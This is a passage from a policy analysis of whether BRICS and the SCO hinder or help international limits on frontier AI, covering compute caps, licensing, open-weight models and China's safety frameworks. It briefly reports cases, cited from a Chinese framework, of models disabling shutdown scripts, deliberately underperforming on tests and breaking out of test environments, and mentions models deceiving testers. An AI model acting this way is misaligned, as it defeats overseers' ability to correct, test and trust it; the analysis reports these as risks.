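The landmine treaty was agreed quickly, partly because the governments that objected stayed away. China, India, Russia and the United States, which were among the countries with the most mines, did not sign it. A compute treaty could leave a similar gap. If only the United States and China accepted a cap, companies could move their training to the Gulf or Central Asia, where several governments want to build large data centres. The two powers would then have to persuade those governments to apply rules they had no part in writing.

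Excluded governments may also reject a fair rule because of who wrote it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of technologically advanced states could divide the world into tiers, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime. The paper cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve the American advantage. Disagreement between two governments was enough to defeat the plan, so limiting talks to a small group does not guarantee agreement.

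Seeking broad participation can weaken the rules. The widely endorsed declaration from February's AI summit in New Delhi contains only voluntary principles, according to CADE. A treaty among fewer states could set stricter rules and admit other states later. BRICS leaders have accepted "complementary" frameworks, which would permit this approach.

The UN can play a central role without giving every state a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it passed within a week by 154 votes to 3. China, India and Russia abstained. The main obstacle in the blocs' position is therefore their insistence on consensus. However, a vote does not bind states that refuse to join. China joined the treaty in 2020, but India, Iran and Russia have not.

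BRICS governments also warn against fragmentation selectively, since they evidently don't mind additional initiatives when a member hosts them. China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in May the ministers praised India's AI summit and the Shanghai conference. This makes their warning less convincing as a principle, though a government could still use it to delay a rival's treaty.

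A bloc could speed up a UN negotiation if its members agreed on a single position, because other governments would then bargain with one party instead of eleven.

### The deadlock of 2026

In May, BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement. Iran and the United Arab Emirates took opposing positions on the war in the Gulf, and India had to issue a chair's statement instead. One of the 63 paragraphs in the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* records "differing views among some members" on the Middle East. Footnotes to two others, on Gaza and on shipping in the Red Sea, note that a member had reservations.

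Nobody recorded a reservation about AI. In the AI paragraph, the ministers call for safety, risk mitigation and wider access to AI resources, and commit themselves to implementing the Rio statement. But a quarrel unrelated to AI kept this paragraph, too, from having the standing of a joint text. Such quarrels are a serious problem for anyone hoping to negotiate limits by consensus. A conference devoted to AI would be less exposed to them than a general declaration, but Iran and the Emirates would both have seats there, and either could hold up an AI text to gain something else.

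In September the leaders did agree on a text after India, according to The Pioneer, bridged the differences between Iran, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia by avoiding explicit blame. This method would work badly for limits on AI. Leaders can condemn aggression without naming the aggressor, but a compute cap has no effect unless it sets a number, and if a red line is left undefined, each government can decide for itself whether it has crossed it.

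The September agreement also suggests that the group may be able to manage ordinary disagreements about AI. The members produced a common text even though, according to Singh and colleagues, the United States and Iran had resumed strikes on each other as the summit opened, six months into their war. But the members have never had to agree on a specific number of chips or a right of inspection, so their unity on AI is largely untested.

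Deadlocks also occur outside BRICS. The Pioneer compared the September breakthrough with the 2023 G20 summit, also in New Delhi, where India had to find wording on Ukraine that both Russia and the Western governments would accept. Rivals that decide by consensus will often get stuck. The blocs make AI limits harder to agree only if they push negotiations into forums that require consensus when a forum with a different rule was available.

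### Licences and models that anyone can copy

The fifth step is about enforcement. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, a regulator can set conditions on how the model is used. The company can screen customers, refuse dangerous requests, keep records and, if necessary, turn the model off.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department was using an export control rather than a safety licence, but the episode shows how quickly a government can act against a hosted model.

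With an open-weight model, the regulator loses most of these powers. Users run their own copies, so the developer cannot see what they ask or cut them off. Users can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. If the authority withdraws the licence, it can punish the developer and ask websites to remove the files, but existing copies will keep working, including in countries that never recognised the licence.

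A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, and this precaution goes with every copy. The Chinese company Moonshot took it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

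| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, probably in part because finding software flaws draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. A licensing authority could require cuts like these, but it would still have to decide whether a score of 81% was acceptable. Moonshot's restraint also achieved less because people could download a rival model that scored higher. A common rule would solve that problem if it covered every developer of capable open models.

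Moonshot made the weights public in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Outsiders with enough money and skill can now try to train the missing material back into the model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. K3 was also open-weight, so other companies could attempt the same. If a regulator had approved K3 because it solved only a third of the hacking tasks, it would have allowed the release of the starting point for a model that solved four-fifths. A test at the time of release is therefore a poor guide to what a model will eventually do.

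Open models also limit what licensing closed ones can achieve. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap persists, refusing to license a closed model would delay public access to comparable hacking capabilities by about half a year. To delay it longer, the licensing authority would also have to cover open models, and most of the capable ones are Chinese.

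Governments can still exert some control after release, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro's nearly 3 trillion parameters take up roughly 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each, about the memory of nineteen H100 chips. That exceeds the sixteen-chip threshold at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require owners to register. Khawam similarly argues that controls can work if governments choose the right chokepoints. But a patient user can run a large model on slower, cheaper memory, and smaller models keep improving.

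### Whether the blocs' support for openness matters

Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve every customer while training the next model. Chinese companies would probably publish weights even if BRICS had never endorsed open-source development.

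The Chinese government could stop open-weight releases. In July Xi called for openness, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that officials did not consider recent releases, including Kimi K3, an unacceptable risk, but thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought new rules might be imminent, but Moonshot published its weights on schedule four months later. The blocs' position could matter more if Beijing restricted releases. Governments that had built services on Chinese models would have a reason to object, and they could quote language that China had signed.

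Openness also helps regulators, who can study a downloaded model's inner workings and keep looking for dangers after release. According to Webster, American and British government testers have examined leading Chinese models and concluded that their offensive cyber capabilities lagged significantly. Such testing would help an authority decide whether to grant a licence, but not enforce it.

It would also be unfair to treat the blocs as the only supporters of open weights. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have all released weights, and some Americans want more such releases. Hedlin urges the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes legal protection for American releases. A treaty that restricted open weights would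 therefore meet resistance in Washington as well as in BRICS capitals.

The shutdown in June gives governments without frontier developers a reason to prefer open models. A ministry abroad that relied on Anthropic's two models would have lost them because of an American order, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban would leave many members of the blocs dependent on a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. These members would have more reason to accept a licensing treaty if it allowed less dangerous models to stay open and guaranteed access to the hosted ones.

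## The case that they could spread safety norms

The blocs could also make a treaty easier to reach. If members came to believe that any responsible government requires certain precautions, such as testing a powerful model before its release, diplomats would have less to disagree about. Political scientists use the term norm diffusion for the spread of a standard of conduct from some states to others through persuasion, imitation, training or pressure. Hardly anyone has made the full case that BRICS and the SCO could spread safety norms this way, but scholars of norms, Chinese officials and researchers in the Global South have each made part of it.

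### How a norm catches on

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, gave the standard account. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they divide its life into three stages:

1. In the emergence stage, committed campaigners persuade some governments to adopt the norm, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform.
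2. Once a critical mass of governments has adopted it, a cascade begins. Others follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because their leaders want legitimacy, a sense of belonging and the good opinion of their peers.
3. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it. Professional training does much of this work.

Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then quickly. Campaigners took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, to persuade twenty states to adopt it. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that this rapid spread, which they call a cascade, rarely begins before a third of all states have adopted a norm. Today that would be about 65 states, and the 38 members, partners and observers of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation could make up more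 than half of them.

Which states join early also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm would fall short of its purpose without it, and add that moral standing can make a state critical too. In the landmine campaign, Britain and France were critical because they produced mines. South Africa was critical because Nelson Mandela's government had great influence, especially in the rest of Africa. On frontier AI, China is critical because it produces frontier models, while Brazil, India or South Africa might be critical because of their moral standing.

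Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them. That is encouraging for red lines on AI, because a large group of smaller states could stigmatise particular uses. It is much less encouraging for a compute cap, because if the United States stayed out, many of the largest training runs would continue however many other states signed.

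The theory explains past cascades better than it predicts new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars cannot specify in advance when a norm will reach its tipping point, and many norms never reach one. The temperance movement failed, although many of its organisers also worked in the successful campaigns against slavery or for women's suffrage.

### What a bloc can add

Governments that distrust a safety rule because it comes from the United States or the European Union may be more open to one from Brazil or India. In July 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat and the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that AI's effects are too far-reaching for a few to decide, Xinhua reported.

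Training may matter more than trust, because both licensing and red lines depend on people who can test models. At the same meeting Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI research institute and sits on the UN's scientific panel, said that Global South countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards. Song presented China's capacity-building as the answer, as one would expect from a Chinese institute, but the lack of capacity is real.

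The blocs could also circulate model laws, ready-made statutes that parliaments adapt to local needs. A UN commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in more than 80 states. A justice ministry with few lawyers could adopt an AI statute the same way, and common definitions would make it easier for governments to recognise one another's licences.

Some scientists in the blocs already want shared standards. BRICS Science Academies (2026), a joint statement by thirteen national academies from member and partner states, proposes a research network that would work on standards, regulatory guidelines, training and benchmarking AI tools. The academies name no frontier risk, focus mostly on uses such as tuberculosis screening and flood warnings, and want regulation to respect "the particularity of each country". Still, a network that can check whether a medical model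 works equally well in Ethiopia and Brazil would have some of the people and equipment needed to test for dangerous capabilities.

Finally, members can vote together in the UN General Assembly. If every UN member voted, the 38 states would supply about two-fifths of the votes needed for a simple majority.

### Safety as a condition of growth

Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them. Brazil's Pix and India's UPI, for example, carry everyday payments for hundreds of millions of people, so an attack that stopped either system for a week would directly damage growth. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, says such attacks are becoming easier because attackers can now give instructions in ordinary language, while defences that rely on fixed rules fall behind. It also says that uneven AI development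 upsets the balance of cyber capability, which presumably hurts countries with few security engineers most.

Fraud is similar, because a criminal can now use a model to write a convincing message in Amharic or Uzbek without knowing the language. Biological misuse could be far worse, because a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread to countries that had never used the model, some of which have few hospital beds.

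Loss of control also crosses borders. TC260 cites cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. A country's networks could be exposed to such a model even if nobody there had a licence to run it.

Governments could present safety rules as protection for development, much as they present rules on food or aircraft. They would probably have most success with rules against misuse. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms spread especially well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. A norm against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals fits that description. Loss of control is harder to campaign on, because the worst outcomes have not happened and the chain of events leading to them is long.

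So far, the argument from interest has not persuaded some of the people it should appeal to. Two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, say in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that the South bears a disproportionate share of AI's burdens, but they mean labour, minerals, land, energy and water. None of their five demands is a limit on frontier models, though one comes close. It calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries have duties and the richest have the heaviest. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would support limits that bind the largest American and Chinese developers first.

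### The Chinese rules that others could copy

China is the only member of either bloc with a substantial set of frontier safety documents to pass on. TC260 has published a framework every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called that version a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

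TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee warns of models that deceive testers and hide their abilities, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also wants work on common guidelines for catastrophic risks, and a larger role for the World AI Cooperation Organization. It acknowledges that open models are hard to control after release, even though Chinese companies publish many of them. The document includes an English version and separate guidance for developers, deployers, operators and users, so a foreign regulator could adopt one part without the rest.

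Li Yangchun, of a state institute for cyberspace studies, said checks on AI would combine companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, as quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Other countries that adopted China's system would therefore be adopting an unfinished one.

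The framework is guidance, but China's registration rules are binding. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is already a form of licensing for release, and a government with no developers of its own could apply the same requirements to foreign services. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety.

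Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary risk framework for frontier models, with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has more recently reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. China also has a counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's frontier AI governance.

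### China in the BRICS chair

China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the summit, as Xi Jinping announced in September (Business Standard, *China to host 2027 Brics summit*, 2026). BRICS works by consensus, so the chair cannot impose a rule, but it decides which meetings to hold and usually writes the first drafts.

Xi (2026) proposed five initiatives in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*. The first would create a BRICS open-source AI community, support cooperation on large language models, and offer seminars and training courses. Another would set up an alliance for training engineers, with mutual recognition of competency standards. Xi also wanted faster progress towards a "consensus-based" global framework for AI governance, but he did not mention safety testing in any of the five initiatives.

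Adding safety testing to these programmes would cost little. The open-source community could ask developers to publish the results of tests for hacking and biological misuse alongside their models, and the courses could teach officials to repeat those tests. The engineers' alliance could add model evaluation to the skills it recognises. Xi said that China had trained more than 200,000 people in five years under its Global Development Initiative. If a future programme of that size taught evaluation to one trainee in a thousand, it would produce 200 evaluators.

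Farhana Paruk, a specialist in China-Africa relations in Cape Town, sees scope for more AI governance dialogues, shared testbeds and digital standards under China's BRICS chairmanship, according to Xinhua's *China's 2027 BRICS chairmanship to further deepen cooperation, says expert* (2026). Testbeds are facilities for trying out AI systems, and could be used by safety inspectors or by companies preparing products for sale. Paruk did not mention frontier risks in the published interview, and Chinese state media have an interest in finding foreign experts who welcome Chinese leadership.

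China has a motive to do more. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. The United States has also given China an opportunity. In November, Donald Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

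### "Safety" may mean censorship

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials use it for protecting people from a model as well as protecting the state from its critics. Sheehan and Singer write of the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on the content of information. TC260's list of AI safety risks includes the output of illegal information and other countries' export controls, which it says threaten the supply of chips and software.

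The registration rules focus heavily on content. TC260's 2024 test requirements for them list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. None of the 31 concerns a model escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. A government that copied the whole system would gain a tool for censorship but learn very little about frontier risk.

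Defenders can reply that a regulator could keep the Chinese procedure, in which a company must pass an assessment before it serves the public, but replace the political questions with ones about dangerous capabilities. The result of a test for whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on the tester's politics. This is a good reply for governments that want to control such capabilities. But both blocs include several governments that mainly want to control speech, and they will copy the censorship first.

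Training raises a similar doubt because it may teach officials to buy and use Chinese products. In July 2025 the China-BRICS AI centre set up a committee of companies, which first produced a guide for AI firms expanding abroad, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). A commercially motivated course can still be useful, and regulators in many fields learn partly from the companies they supervise. But somebody should check whether graduates can test Chinese models well enough to find failures, and whether they are free to publish the results.

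### Would China pass on limits it has not accepted?

Lim reports that on the day TC260 released its new framework, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over an essay on AI safety. The ministry called proposals to slow frontier development "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. These positions are compatible if Beijing favours safeguards on AI but rejects limits on how fast developers advance. In that case, China could help spread licensing and some red lines but would be a poor advocate for a low compute cap.

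Some Chinese institutions also rank frontier risks fairly low. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of artificial general intelligence but treated it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion, one speaker thought that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, is more pessimistic and considers China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments "low".

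People can campaign for a norm even when their government hesitates to adopt it. The United States and Britain produced some of the first suffrage campaigners, yet granted women the vote ten to twenty years after the pioneering countries. In China, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University has called for investment in research to define red lines, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI has proposed an international effort to define them, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Leading Chinese and foreign scientists also called for red lines in the "Shanghai Consensus", which they signed on the sidelines of the 2025 World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

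A more serious problem is that the blocs already promote other norms. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that a new norm has to compete with existing ones, and that clear, specific norms tend to be more effective. The principle that every country may develop AI is easy to understand and repeat, while the principle that AI should be safe and controllable leaves open what anyone must do. If the blocs promote both at the same summits and courses, the right to develop could spread much further than the duty to test. Supporters of safety rules would do better to build on what members already believe, for instance by arguing that a sovereign state has the right to keep an untested model out of its hospitals and power grid.

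### What would count as transmission

Friendly language about safety can spread widely without changing how anyone builds or releases a model. Evidence that the blocs had passed on a norm relevant to frontier AI would have to meet four conditions:

1. The rule names a frontier risk, such as autonomous hacking, help with biological weapons or resistance to shutdown. "Responsible AI" is too broad.
2. It gives someone a duty, for example by requiring a developer to test for that risk before release.
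3. It provides a way to check, with an agreed test and a person outside the company who can see the results.
4. A country that did not already have the rule adopts it in domestic law, so that a court or regulator can enforce it.

The material that China and its partners might spread in 2027 meets these conditions very unevenly:

| Candidate | Frontier risk named | Duty | Way to check | Domestic law |
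|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Yes, several | Guidance only | Outlined, with gaps in testing | No |
| China's registration of generative AI services | No, mostly content | Yes | Assessment before registration | Yes, in China |
| Science academies' proposed network | No | No | Benchmarking, for unspecified purposes | No |
| Xi's open-source AI initiative | No | No | No | No |

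If China added the framework's tests for deception and autonomous hacking to the compulsory assessment in its registration rules, it would have a complete rule of its own to export. Indonesia, for example, could then meet the fourth condition by requiring the same tests for any powerful model that its banks or ministries use.

Even such a law would not prove that a bloc had influenced it, because Indonesia might have copied the European Union or responded to an attack at home. Researchers would need to trace the connection through shared wording, the careers of officials who took the courses, or ministers' explanations to parliament. Earlier signs may appear in how governments justify themselves. When Finnemore and Sikkink inferred that a norm against landmines existed, part of their evidence was that the United States felt it had to explain why it still used them in Korea. If a BRICS government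 released a powerful model untested and then felt obliged to explain itself to the other members, a norm of testing would have begun to take hold, even if no parliament had yet acted.

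## The case that other powers decide the outcome

A third view is that the blocs' positions hardly matter, though the arguments that they obstruct limits and that they could spread safety norms both assume otherwise. Two countries and a few companies produce frontier AI. If Washington and Beijing wanted to cap training runs, nothing in the Rio statement would stop them, and if either refused, the largest runs would continue even if BRICS unanimously endorsed a cap.

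This view is right only if a few governments control most of the world's compute and those governments, rather than the blocs, are holding limits back. The evidence on both points is good, though it supports the view much better for a high cap than for a low one.

### Where the compute is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. The estimate is based on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. The other sixteen full members of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation share the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan and everyone else. Ownership is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

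Spending plans suggest that the gap will last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of the country's GDP. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings.

The contrast is sharpest between single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia performs like 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Using satellite images, they estimated the power supply from the number and size of the cooling units and looked for turning fans to see which buildings were running. They used Huawei's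 sales to work out which chips were inside. In a broad search of China, they found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Their estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger now has roughly the capacity that the world's largest AI data centre, a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, had in August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months.

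Chinese companies are much closer to American companies in models than in chips. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, although the United States has roughly seven times the compute. This may be partly because Chinese companies use chips missing from the official figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies also rent foreign data centres, which gives them the equivalent of another million H100s this year and could give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). An inspector who counted only the chips in China would miss much of the compute Chinese developers can use.

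### How many governments a cap would need

A cap on training compute holds only if it covers every place where somebody could break it, and how many such places there are depends on how high the cap is. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training, so one chip contributes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing the cap by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to break it in that time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, which gives a rough price for such a cluster.

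| Cap on one training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 100 days | Rough cost | Compared with Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $23 million | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $230 million | 4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $2.3 billion | 36% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $23 billion | 3.6 times as large |

Most of the sites that could break a cap of 10^27 FLOP are in the United States, and a Chinese developer would have to link several large campuses or run one for about a year to exceed it. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would therefore cover nearly everyone able to break the cap. With a cap of 10^26, the few other countries that have, or are building, very large data centres would also have to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the ceiling at 10^24, which a rich university could exceed, so almost every country where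 somebody can buy a few hundred chips would have to join.

The third view therefore holds only if the cap is high. This is a problem for campaigners who want the lowest cap, because they most need the cooperation of BRICS and SCO governments. Better training methods will add to the problem, because regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to offset them, and each reduction would leave more countries able to exceed it.

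A cap on compute could also start with controls on the supply of chips. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch lithography machines and on memory made largely in South Korea. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea belong to neither bloc. Together with the United States, they could stop new chips from reaching a country that refused the cap, but they could do nothing about chips already there. They would probably have to act outside the UN, since Taiwan cannot join a UN treaty.

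### Washington refuses international rules

Donald Trump has rejected international limits more bluntly than the BRICS leaders have in any joint text. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. Earlier in the same debate, President Lula of Brazil, which chaired BRICS in 2025, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

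In November Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

At home his administration relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord has the outside checks that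 Britain wants in its Manchester Compact, but it is only between one government and six companies.

The administration also controls some releases directly. An executive order in June invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and included an explicit statement that it did not create a licence. That month the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The administration is evidently willing to decide who may use a frontier model, but it refuses to share that decision with anyone else.

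### Which side is the tighter constraint

The United States is clearly a bigger obstacle to a compute cap at present than BRICS and the SCO are. Even if both blocs endorsed a cap, the United States, which has 72% of the compute, would still be outside it. A US endorsement would allow negotiators to begin serious work with China, and the blocs' clauses on development and sovereignty would then start to matter.

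BRICS and the United States are closer on licensing. The BRICS leaders defend each country's right to regulate, and the Trump administration exercises that right, so both could accept national licences. Neither has agreed to be bound by a foreign regulator's decision. The United States would be harder to persuade, because most of the companies that would need a licence are American and its officials can already regulate them without a treaty.

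Red lines are harder to judge. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen would rule out a broad treaty, but perhaps not a narrow ban on some of the "bad elements", such as attacks on hospitals. The SCO's Bishkek passage on deliberate misuse concerns the same narrow area. Neither Washington nor the blocs have said they would accept a ban on a model capability.

Comparisons like this can quickly become outdated. A serious accident or a new president could change American policy within months, while the blocs have repeated their demands for access and sovereignty through several chairmanships. Objections from the blocs that may not matter this year could therefore be decisive in 2029.

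AI companies might also act on their own. If the leading American developers slowed down together, as some of their leaders have proposed, they would restrict frontier training more than any declaration could. But Chinese companies are six to nine months behind, so the Americans would soon have to choose between resuming and losing their lead. They would therefore want China to join the slowdown.

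### What China discusses with Washington

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI without the blocs. American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed it in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical and contain no limits of any kind.

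The governments could not agree on a name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version still refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial in itself, but it suggests that agreeing on a definition of self-replication would take a lot of work.

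Progress since then has been modest. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, either government can decide that a model's escape was not serious enough to report.

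Even so, China has gone further on incident reporting in these talks than in any bloc text. Neither the Rio statement nor the passages on AI from Tianjin and Bishkek provide for it, yet Beijing accepted a reporting channel from its main rival. It did so less than two weeks after the New Delhi summit, and outside the UN, which the BRICS leaders had wanted at the centre of AI governance. The Rio wording on complementary frameworks leaves room for this, but China's conduct suggests that bloc language will not stop Beijing from making a private arrangement when it sees an advantage.

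On limits themselves, China's position is closer to what it signs with its partners. Its foreign ministry has dismissed proposals to slow frontier development, and the right to develop AI protects a country that is trying to catch up. But China's disadvantage in compute could give it a reason to accept some limits. An equal ceiling on training runs would constrain the United States more, because American companies could no longer make full use of their sevenfold advantage in compute. Freezing each country's present stock of chips would make that advantage permanent. A Chinese negotiator might well consider the ceiling but reject the freeze, whatever BRICS had said about either.

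### Members with different suppliers

The other members have little compute of their own and buy it from different places, which makes a common position on limits hard to sustain:

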